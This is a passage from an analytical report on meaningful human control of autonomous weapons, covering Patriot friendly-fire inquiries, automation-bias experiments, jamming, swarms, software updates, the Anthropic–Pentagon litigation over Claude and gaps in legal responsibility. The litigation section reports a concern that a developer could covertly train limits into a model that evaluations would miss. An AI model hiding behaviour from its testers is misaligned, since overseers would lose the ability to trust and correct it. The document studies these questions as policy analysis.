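The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and most of them were in place before the crew saw the symbol. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered models from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been based on the known Iraqi threat. Planners had routed returning aircraft without considering where the Patriot batteries were. The other six factors were the rules of engagement, the crew's training, the battery's isolation, its identification procedures, the faulty transponder, and misleading instructions for aircraft flying without one.

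Hawley traces the problem back to operator training. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for relying on rote drills. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied.

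The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, criticised Patriot's largely automatic way of operating. It thought this suited heavy missile attacks but not a war in which the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles.

Two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. As a share of all 41,000 sorties, the rate was only about one in 20,000, although many of those aircraft may never have come near a battery. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements, and a crew that always believed the computer would almost always have been right. How far an operator should trust an alert therefore depends on how common real threats are, and the Patriot crews' training didn't reflect this.

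### Whether operators have become a formality

Bode and Watts think the problem extends well beyond Patriot. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air-defence systems and studied failures involving four, including the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a Ukrainian one in 2020. They conclude that as militaries gave machines more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, with roles that are "minimal but impossibly complex". The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate Patriot described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". After hours of doing very little, an operator may have to judge almost immediately whether a complicated system has made a mistake.

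Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, add that states are setting a standard through practice. No government has announced that a brief chance to veto the machine is enough, but if armed forces keep operating this way, the practice comes to seem normal. In the expert group's talks, Ireland, for example, said that existing practice already meets its proposed standard of control, but if Bode and her colleagues are right, existing practice is a poor benchmark.

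This research is better evidence of how supervision fails than of how often it fails. Operators may have stopped many mistaken engagements that never led to an inquiry, and a catalogue of technical features doesn't show how crews use them. Such accidents have happened recently as well as in the early years of automation. In December 2024, a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both aviators ejected safely. These facts alone don't show whether the software or the people made the mistake.

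### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment on it in a military setting, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it.

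They changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but this understates how often they deferred when the advice contradicted them. There were only two answers and the advice was random, so it should have contradicted them about half the time. If they seldom abandoned an answer that the advice supported, they deferred in nearly half of all disagreements.

When the advice came from an AI, participants with a moderate amount of knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers. Their predicted rate of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

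These figures measure reliance better than they measure bias, because Horowitz and Kahn counted any change of answer, including changes that corrected a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance. Someone who is nearly guessing may be sensible to follow advice from a well-tested system. A trained crew should have better grounds for disagreeing with it.

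The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, uses nearly the same task, with the answer again coming before the advice. A Patriot crew sees the computer's classification from the start and may never form an independent opinion, so real operators could find it harder to disagree than these experiments suggest. Where time allows, designers could ask operators for their own judgement before showing them the computer's.

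### When a person approves every strike

Software that recommends targets isn't an autonomous weapon, but it raises the similar problem of whether human approval catches the machine's mistakes.

Armed forces seem to be using AI more in decisions about targets, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. Much less is publicly known about how carefully people check its recommendations. Militaries seldom publish how long officers spend on each one or how many they reject, so reports of approvals within seconds remain contested.

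Even a reliable figure for how long officers take to review a target would be hard to interpret, since an officer might need only seconds to confirm a target she has watched all day. It would be more useful to know what share of wrong recommendations officers reject. Suppose the software recommends 100 targets and ten are wrong. If officers reject two of the ten and approve everything else, eight of the 98 strikes are wrong. An officer approved every strike, but the error rate fell only from 10% to about 8%.

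A military could measure how much control crews have over the autonomous weapons they supervise by mixing false targets with real ones during exercises. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into scans.

### Training, displays and staffing

Defenders of supervision can reply that Patriot's crews were badly prepared and that better preparation would help. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on accidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences to conclude that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and better processes.

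Horowitz and Kahn's results offer some support. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, the share of relevant changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. However, nobody in the experiment received AI training, and people who already know about AI may differ from others in many ways.

The Army's experience since 2003 is less encouraging. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. In 2006 it tested new software and a coordination centre meant to give commanders a fuller picture of the airspace. According to Hawley, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too frequent in the test. But the crews had completed their scheduled training without reaching the required performance,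 so the test is better evidence of the effects of inadequate training than of the limits of good training.

Over a decade later, Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer than before, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. After more than 35 years of work on Patriot, he was no longer sure what training would be adequate for this kind of supervision. People are poor at staying alert when nothing happens, and the extreme situations in which they most need to intervene are hard to reproduce in simulators.

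Some organisations do sustain vigilance. Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks, where people stay wary and catch small errors early. Several had to build a distinct culture to do this, which often put them at odds with their parent organisations. A military could do the same for crews of autonomous weapons, but it would have to give up some of the savings in people and training that make automation attractive.

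Better design should also help if operators are involved early enough. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only in final testing, too late to change the basic design. The result is often a confusing interface. In the F/A-18 case, a warning on the director's screen that readying a launcher would fire it might have helped more than another week of drills. Just Security notes that intervention can become largely symbolic when an interface hides uncertainty.

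Adding human authority also creates risk, however. After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in that war, and so shot down no more friendly aircraft. But the approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, which is a version of Singapore's argument about speed. Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

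### Supervision and the earlier stages

These findings don't clearly favour either side. The ICRC and Ireland can point out that they asked for people who can foresee a weapon's effects and act on their judgement, not merely for someone to be present. The Patriot cases support that stricter demand and suggest that states should test whether ordinary crews can meet it.

The United States and Israel can point out that many of the best remedies for Patriot's problems, such as narrower classification criteria, safer routes for returning aircraft and the right identification codes, needed to be in place before the engagement. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. That is largely true of a missing abort function, but a communications set or an identification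 code can be added after that.

The earlier stages are not enough on their own. People set Patriot's classification criteria, rules of engagement and airspace plan in advance, and all three contributed to the Tornado's loss. The RAF inquiry thought that a better view of the wider situation would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board also recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training to support it.

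The United Kingdom and Australia treat the operator as one control among several, so it is useful for them to ask which mistakes only an operator can catch. These will mostly be mistakes that nobody foresaw, such as attacking the radar when families have stopped beside it. An air force that added a radio to the munition so that an operator could abort an attack would therefore also have to keep a second drone overhead, show him what the munition was about to attack, and train him against false alarms. Otherwise, he might never know when to abort.

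## How changing technology moves the point of human decision

In the radar example, a radio link would move the last useful human decision from 06:00 to 06:40, unless the enemy jammed the link. Jamming would not change the munition, the crew or the law, so a rule that tied human judgement to one fixed moment would fit only one of the two cases.

The last point at which a person can make a useful decision also moves when weapons search for longer, when fewer people oversee larger groups of weapons, and when software changes after fielding. The direction of this change is clearer than its extent. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks.

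### Jamming

In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A link is most likely to fail near the target, where the drone flies low and enemy jammers are close. One remedy is onboard guidance software. The pilot picks out a vehicle on the video, and the software steers the drone over the last stretch even if the picture freezes. The expert group's definition excludes this kind of attack because a person has chosen the specific target, but it covers a drone that flies into a jammed area and finds a vehicle by itself.

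*Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, Reuters, March 2026) described AI-assisted weapons used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous. By October, Hindustan Times had reported that a drone in Ukraine chose its own target and killed three people, though one attack doesn't show how common such attacks are.

Onboard guidance moves the choice of target earlier, to the last moment the pilot has clear video or, for a drone that searches, to when someone loads the target profile before launch. The pilot no longer gets a final look before impact. Someone must also decide in advance what the weapon should do if it loses contact, such as continue, turn back or destroy itself. For a drone already diving at a tank in open country, continuing may be reasonable. For the radar munition, with three villages nearby, breaking off would be much safer. But if every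 weapon breaks off when it loses contact, the enemy can defeat them all with a jammer, so armed forces will be tempted to make "continue" the factory setting, which would then apply to thousands of attacks.

Drones can withstand jamming without being autonomous. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones controlled through a thin trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The pilot can watch and steer until impact, though the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag. Designers who say that jamming forced them to use autonomy should have to explain why a cable wouldn't have worked.

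### Longer flights and longer searches

In early 2026 the United States used a new attack drone, the LUCAS, in its war with Iran. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said that it costs less than $100,000 and can travel a couple of thousand kilometres. At 180 kilometres an hour, roughly the speed of the Iranian Shahed drone that the Americans copied, a flight of 2,000 kilometres takes about eleven hours. A commander who sends the drone against a particular building has chosen the target, but she can't know who will be inside when it arrives. If she instead sent a weapon that spent those eleven hours searching for a target, she also wouldn't know what it would strike.

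Planners have to forecast civilian movements over half a day, and the commander no longer gets a last look before the strike. Someone must now decide how long her judgement remains valid and who may renew it.

A state could require the weapon to stop unless a person renews its permission every half hour. That would guard against outdated judgements, but it depends on a reliable communications link. A six-hour mission needs eleven renewals. If each signal has a 90% chance of getting through, independently of the others, only about 31% of missions will run to the end. If the weapon stops only after two missed renewals in a row, about 91% will, but the last human judgement may then be up to an hour old. Real jamming tends to persist, so failures would cluster and the 91% figure would be lower. Choosing between these rules means deciding how much risk to civilians to accept in return for a more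 dependable weapon, so the choice shouldn't be left to a software team.

### Many weapons and few people

At the price Horowitz gave, a hundred drones cost less than $10 million, though he hesitated to call the Iran operation a campaign of massed precision weapons. A low price doesn't determine how many people operate the drones, but trained operators are expensive, so militaries have an incentive to give each operator more weapons.

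Suppose each weapon needs a human judgement once every ten minutes, and each judgement takes two minutes. One operator can then handle at most five weapons. Twenty weapons need four operators, even without allowing for breaks or for several requests arriving together. A military with only one operator for twenty weapons has to speed up judgements, let weapons wait, or stop requiring a judgement on each target.

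In *Meaningful Human Command*, a chapter with the same title as Devitt's paper, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) expect people to move from controlling robots to commanding them as robots become more numerous and more autonomous. They start from "mission command", the practice in which a commander sets the aim, the acceptable risk and the limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve the aim. They consider "meaningful human control" too restrictive because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail.

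This is probably a fair description of where large groups are heading, but the analogy is weak on the points that matter most legally. A lieutenant can understand why his commander wants a bridge intact, notice that an order no longer serves that aim, and stand trial for what he does. Hepworth and his colleagues acknowledge that several principles of mission command apply to machines only in some contexts.

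When weapons operate in a large group, people decide how much harm is acceptable by writing rules for the whole group before launch, and they no longer examine each target individually. Someone must also decide how many weapons one person may supervise and which cases the software must refer to that person. If the software selects these cases poorly, a supervisor could attentively approve easy cases and never see the doubtful ones, even if she has no automation bias.

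The munitions also share software, so if one mistakes a type of lorry for a radar vehicle, the other eleven will probably make the same mistake. This strengthens the case for the limit on engagements that Norway and Nigeria wanted to keep, provided the limit covers the whole group. For example, the group might have to stop after three strikes until a person has looked at what it hit.

### Software that changes after fielding

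Some AI changes only when engineers replace it, including Claude, a language model that the American company Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a deployed Claude model is static, and updating it means training a complete replacement. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before the Pentagon approves it for operations, so someone can refuse the new model however different it is.

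A weapon that learned during use would have no fixed version for reviewers to assess. There is little public evidence that any state has fielded one. In the near future, engineers are more likely to retrain the software on recordings sent back from the weapons and release a new version every few weeks. Each version would be fixed, but reviewers may struggle to keep up.

Under this arrangement, people must decide how to label past strikes, a decision that is easily overlooked. If an analyst marks the attack beside the families as a success because it destroyed the radar, the next version of the software will learn from that label. If nobody investigates strikes at all, engineers may inadvertently train the software to repeat its mistakes.

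Frequent updates also require people to decide early which functions an update may change. Reviewing one finished weapon no longer provides assurance, and commanders have to decide whether to accept a new version, delay it or return to the old one. They may lack the legal right to alter the weapon themselves. Trope (2026), in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, explains that the Pentagon needs contractors to grant it intellectual property rights if it wants to modify military AI with or without their participation. A contracting officer who negotiates a licence therefore decides who will be able to correct the weapon years later.

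### Two opposite inferences from better software

If the next radar munition recognises its targets far better than the present one, a government could infer that relying on the decision at launch has become more defensible, because the munition will more often do what the commander intended. This inference is sound for distinction but weaker for proportionality, unless the software can also recognise people nearby and someone has programmed how it should respond to them.

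One can also draw the opposite conclusion from how engineers achieve the improvement. A receiver that compares pulses with forty stored patterns can go wrong in a limited number of ways. A large neural network that interprets a whole scene may handle situations nobody programmed it for, but it may also fail in unforeseen ways. Test results may then be a weaker guide to how it will behave elsewhere, which makes it less defensible to rely on early decisions.

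Both inferences can be true of the same weapon, as these invented error rates show:

| | Error rate in familiar settings | Error rate in unfamiliar settings | Overall, if 10% of missions are unfamiliar | Overall, if 60% are unfamiliar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old software | 2% | 2.5% | 2.05% | 2.3% |
| New software | 0.2% | 4% | 0.58% | 2.48% |

In ordinary tests, the new software would make a tenth as many errors as the old. But outside the settings in which engineers tested it, its error rate rises twentyfold, while the old software's rises by a quarter. The new software would still make fewer errors overall until about 55% of missions took place in unfamiliar settings. Despite its better test results, a commander sending it somewhere new would find its behavior much harder to predict than the old software's.

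The most useful measurement would therefore be the gap in performance between the two kinds of setting. Independent testers would have to choose some of the settings and keep them secret from the developers, who could otherwise train the software on them. If the gap shrank from one version to the next, the case for relying on early decisions would be stronger. Testers should also record their predicted error rate before the weapon is fielded, so that investigators can compare it with the rate in actual attacks. The limits of a clean test record apply here too, and the unfamiliar settings need many trials of their own.

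When software is updated, testers should count the errors the update introduces as well as the total. Suppose the old version makes 20 errors in 1,000 recorded cases, and the new one corrects 18 of them but gets eight other cases wrong. The total falls by half, to ten, but eight of those errors are new, so crews who had learned the old version's weaknesses will be watching for the wrong errors. Testers should also measure how often the software stops when it encounters something unfamiliar, and how often it continues with high confidence and is wrong. A weapon that reliably recognises unfamiliar situations could justify more reliance on early human decisions, even if it can't handle those situations.

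### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over Claude brought the reliability of general-purpose AI before two American courts. According to the district court, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions on military use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

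The company's objection to fully autonomous weapons was conditional. On 26 February its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such weapons, which take people out of the loop entirely and automate the selection and engagement of targets, might prove critical to national defence. But he considered today's most advanced AI "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and said that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He added that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted. The statement gave no error rate, so outsiders can't tell how far short the models fall or when the objection would lapse.

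The Pentagon answered mainly with an argument about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. The company refused his terms. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. In a memo supporting the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

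There is a good case for Hegseth's principle, because a company's executives answer to no electorate and know little about a particular operation. Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. If so, a company employee could have been making decisions during an operation, which is close to the example Belgium later used in Geneva. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions, and Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

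The courts reached different results under different laws:

- In March the California court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction. On 27 August it ruled for the company on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process, and misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries.
- On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation, which rested on a 2018 law. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product's operation, even without a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The dissenting judge thought that the law required subversive or deceptive conduct.

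The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but not out of the whole federal government. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and that the government opposed this on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

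The two courts also described the developer's power differently. The California court found that the ban on autonomous warfare existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic couldn't enforce it technically, see how the military was using Claude, or shut down a deployed model. The appeals court reasoned that Anthropic's training shapes what each new version will do, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). These findings are compatible, because a developer may have no control over a model already in use but considerable influence over its replacement. It therefore makes decisions about military use when it signs a contract and each time it trains a new version, long before any commander plans an attack.

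A developer's refusal is a weak safeguard if the military can turn to another developer. Hours after the designation, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The reported terms bar the use of OpenAI's AI to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. But Directive 3000.09 allows weapons to select and engage targets after activation, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so under these terms it still decides when a person must be involved.

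The litigation also bears on how much tests can show. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* reports that Anthropic, in its brief to the appeals court, said the government had abandoned its claim that the company could control deployed models. According to the brief, the government was now concerned that Anthropic might secretly train in limits that the Pentagon's testing would miss. If tests can miss a hidden refusal, they can presumably also miss a hidden tendency to misidentify targets. The risks aren't identical, because a saboteur would deliberately try to evade the tests. Still, the government's argument is in tension with the confidence the United States has expressed in Geneva that testing before use can support much of the necessary human judgement.

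### Writing rules that last

If states had agreed ten years ago to require a radio link and an abort button on every autonomous weapon, a state could comply by installing a link that almost never worked under heavy jamming. A weapon with a fibre-optic link would break the rule even though it gave its operator better control. A fixed ratio of weapons to operators would have similar problems, because five slow weapons over empty sea need less attention than one over a town.

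Rules about effects last longer. The requirement that people be able to anticipate and limit what a weapon does applies equally to a jammed drone, a large group and next year's software. But it doesn't give a commander a way to judge whether eleven hours is too long, or an engineer a limit on how often the software may fail. According to Varella, the United States proposed replacing human control with "good faith human judgement and care" in March 2026. That wording would rarely need updating because it sets almost no specific requirements for designers.

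A performance standard can be specific without prescribing a technique. For example, the CCW's amended mines protocol allows at most 10% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 to still work as a mine after 120 days. Manufacturers can choose the mechanism. The same protocol requires anti-personnel mines to give a signal equivalent to at least eight grams of iron, which assumes that people will keep searching with metal detectors.

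States could set similar standards for how reliably an autonomous weapon stops when its authorised period ends, or how often it breaks off an attack when civilians come into view. They could put the figures in an annex that is easier to revise than the main text. Such standards work only for functions that testers can measure, so they wouldn't cover proportionality.

The expert group has addressed changing technology mainly through its definition of these weapons. In 2023 it concluded that any description of them must consider how the technology might develop, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Delegates argued in 2025 over whether to add "identify" to "select and engage". The group's September 2026 text replaced "can", used in the December 2025 text, with "is capable of", which means nearly the same. More importantly, the group considered but did not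 adopt proposals based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair later told the preparatory meeting that the definition was meant to "withstand the test of time".

If autonomous weapons are defined by capability, a manufacturer can't escape the definition by calling a weapon a reconnaissance drone, and a piloted drone falls within it once an update lets it find and attack targets alone. It is less clear whether the definition covers a drone that has the cameras, the processor and the warhead but not yet the software. If it doesn't, a state could keep thousands of these drones outside the rules until a war began, and might then take only an afternoon to decide to make them autonomous.

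## Who answers for a failure, and what is learned after use

Spreading human control over a weapon's whole life makes it harder to assign responsibility when the weapon hits the wrong target. Politicians, engineers, testers, commanders and operators have each decided part of what it did, and perhaps none of them had the knowledge and intent that criminal law requires. Critics see this as the main objection to counting decisions at every stage as human control. Defenders reply that armed forces have always divided decisions among many people and can still work out who was responsible.

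### A lorry with a weather radar

On a later mission, the imaginary radar-attacking munition dives at a lorry and kills the two people in it. The lorry belongs to a civilian flood-warning service and carries a small weather radar, whose pulses resemble those of a military radar type that the commander had selected. The camera check doesn't catch the mistake because none of the training photographs showed a civilian lorry with a dish on its back.

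The testers had described this gap three years earlier in an annex to their report and recommended collecting more photographs. The programme manager accepted the risk until the next software update, which budget cuts then delayed. He left the annex out of his summary for the lawyers and the certifying authority, so the commander never heard of it.

| Person | Knew of the gap | Knew of the attack | Could have prevented the strike |
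| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers | No | No | Yes, with more varied photographs |
| Testers | Yes | No | Only by persuading the programme manager |
| Programme manager | Yes | No | Yes, by delaying approval or warning users |
| Lawyers and certifying authority | No | No | Yes, if they had asked for the full report |
| Commander | No | Yes | Yes, by choosing another area or weapon |
| Launch crew | No | Yes | Only by refusing the order |

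Almost everyone could have done something, but nobody knew about both the gap and the attack.

### Where the gap in responsibility comes from

Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises his argument, manufacturers normally answer for defects in their products, but they can't foresee everything an autonomous algorithm will do and are hard to hold responsible for behaviour they couldn't control. Society must then, he argues, either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for some of its actions. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), Robert Sparrow extended the idea to lethal autonomous weapons.

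The lorry case doesn't fit Matthias's argument well, because the testers had predicted the problem in writing. One office knew about the problem and another ordered the attack, and criminal law doesn't add together what several people knew. This could happen even if the software were perfectly predictable. It may well be more common than the problem Matthias describes, since large organisations often lose track of warnings.

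*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of drone swarms in crisis management, summarises four responsibility gaps that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish. A culpability gap exists when nobody is to blame for a harm. Gaps in moral and public accountability exist when nobody can explain why the harm happened, and a gap in active responsibility exists when nobody was in a position to prevent it.

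These gaps need different remedies. Good records could explain the strike on the lorry without making anyone guilty of a crime. The programme manager could have warned the munition's users, so on paper there was no gap in active responsibility, but perhaps nobody had told him that warning them was his job.

*The Accountability Horizon* also proves that accountability is impossible for groups of people and AI agents under certain formal conditions. This result applies to a weapon only if those conditions hold in the armed force that uses it. An armed force can change some of its arrangements, such as who must receive a warning.

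### Three kinds of responsibility

Individual criminal responsibility works best at the stage of use. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, while the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians. The commander reasonably believed she was attacking a military radar, so she would probably be acquitted under either standard. The programme manager consciously accepted a risk, but he didn't order the attack or know about it. Criminal law applies more easily to the earlier stages if someone deliberately builds a weapon to attack civilians.

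Command responsibility, under which commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, doesn't help much because it presupposes that a subordinate committed a crime, which a munition can't do. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that, under the leading authority, it isn't enough to show that a commander knew what a system could do. A weapon acting at machine speed may also give its commander no warning before it causes harm.

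Military law also punishes lesser faults, and in the United States negligence alone can make a service member guilty of dereliction of duty. If the programme manager was a service member, he might face a court martial under a similar rule for how he handled the annex, though not for killing anyone.

State responsibility covers every stage at which soldiers or officials act, and it doesn't generally require a guilty mind. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, Türkiye called it well settled that a state answers for its organs, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The testers and the commander both acted for the state, so it can't excuse itself by saying they never spoke to each other. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* concludes that a state's responsibility can rest on the decision to authorise, so a delay between authorisation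 and attack doesn't excuse the state either.

But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule, and not every mistaken strike violates IHL. The government would argue that its commander did everything feasible to verify the target. The victims' best answer is that sending her a one-page warning was also feasible. Even if that is right, the families would struggle to claim compensation themselves, because international claims are normally between governments.

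The lawyer Rebecca Crootof has proposed a remedy called "war torts". According to *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026), she argues that harm from autonomous weapons needs a regime of state responsibility because no individual acts with the required intent. Compensation from the state could help victims' families, but it wouldn't punish anyone, and a rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war.

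Manufacturers' liability is usually a matter of domestic law and applies mainly to design and production, and again when a company releases an update. The missing photographs are arguably an ordinary defect, but some legal systems protect military suppliers. Under a 1988 US Supreme Court decision, contractors are generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. Because the government's testers found the gap, the munition's manufacturer would have a good chance of meeting the last condition.

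### Whether chains of command and records are enough

Responsibility for a failure can be divided, and intent hard to prove, even when the weapon is not autonomous. In October 2015 the crew of an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. A US military investigation blamed human errors, compounded by failures of procedures and equipment. The chain of command made it possible to establish who had done what, and the military took disciplinary or administrative action against 16 people. It brought no criminal charges, on the ground that the attack was unintentional and therefore not a war crime.

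Hughes argues that existing law is sufficient in most cases if it treats the people in each layer of control as acting through the weapon. But he also suggests a modest change in the law for weapons reviewers, and he discusses "procurement responsibility" alongside command responsibility in his thesis. Procurement responsibility might apply to people such as the programme manager, who made an important decision long before the attack.

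Better records could also change what people know. Suppose the air force had required the commander to sign a one-page warning about weather radars before using the munition. If she had then launched it over a district full of them without further checks, a prosecutor could argue that she was reckless. More probably, she would have asked where the weather radars were and chosen another area. Devitt's advance control directive could serve this purpose if it recorded the weapon's known faults as well as the commander's instructions. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a similar tool, a matrix that links a swarm's actions to the engineers, operators, commanders and organisations behind them.

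However, people who know that a signed warning could be used against them have a reason not to ask for one. Whoever holds the warning should therefore be required to pass it on, and the munition should stay in storage until the recipient has decided how to respond.

Signatures can also shift blame to the wrong people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about software, not weapons, describes how people can be held responsible for a failure because they were close to it, not because they had control over it. One remedy it offers is to move responsibility to the role that already holds the controls. Asking the launch crew to sign a 400-page test report would instead make them responsible for testing they didn't control.

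Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. This claim is too strong for state responsibility, since a state can be responsible even if no individual controlled the strike. It is more convincing for criminal responsibility, because it is hard to blame someone for a strike they couldn't foresee or prevent.

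The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, initiated by the Netherlands and South Korea, wants national policies to guarantee human responsibility across the life cycle on the basis of rigorous testing (Korea JoongAng Daily, *Global commission on military AI use calls for legally binding agreements*, 2025). In the lorry case, the testing worked but nobody acted on the result.

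### What people have to do after a strike

Someone first has to establish what the munition hit. From the air, a flood-warning service's burnt-out lorry with a dish can look like a successful strike. Analysts need photographs of the wreckage, witness accounts and a way for civilians to report mistakes. The service would probably notice the loss within hours, but it would need to know whom to contact.

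Investigators then compare the strike with what people intended. The lorry was inside the commander's rectangle, the munition struck within the authorised period, and the pulses appeared to match a radar type she had selected. The strike was therefore within the authorised limits, and the fault was probably in the munition's target profile. If the munition had struck outside the rectangle, investigators would look for a navigation fault instead.

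They also have to preserve the exact software version, the radar library, the training photographs, the full test report and the log from the launch console before anyone overwrites them. Because the munition has no radio, they will have to reconstruct its last moments by running the same software on similar images.

The manufacturer may own some of this material, so the contract should guarantee access to it. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the expert group adopted its report that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data sets. Türkiye probably meant sharing with other governments, but a company could use a similar argument to resist an inquiry by its own customer.

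The people who decide whether anyone broke the law shouldn't report to the commander or the programme manager. The Hoover Institution essay recommends the example of plane crash investigators, who determine whether the user or the equipment failed, then search the logs for whoever was responsible for the inadequate training or faulty component. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because under international rules civil air accident investigations exist to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. Witnesses may speak more freely as a result. A military would probably do best with two inquiries, one to find the cause quickly and another to consider charges.

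Finally, the findings must reach people who can act on them. Engineers need to add the missing photographs, testers need to check the new version, and instructors need to warn crews about the old one. In the meantime, commanders can order crews to keep the munition away from weather radars. They should give that order the same day, because every munition in storage has the same gap. Assessors should also examine a sample of apparently successful strikes, since some mistakes will never produce a complaint.

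There is little public evidence that any armed force does all this for autonomous weapons. The inquiries into Patriot's friendly-fire accidents are among the best-documented examples.

The December 2025 rolling text of the GGE on LAWS said that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate, report and act on incidents that may involve violations of IHL. A near miss that clearly broke no rule would fall outside this requirement, even if it revealed the same fault as the strike on the lorry.

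### The argument over traceability and explainability

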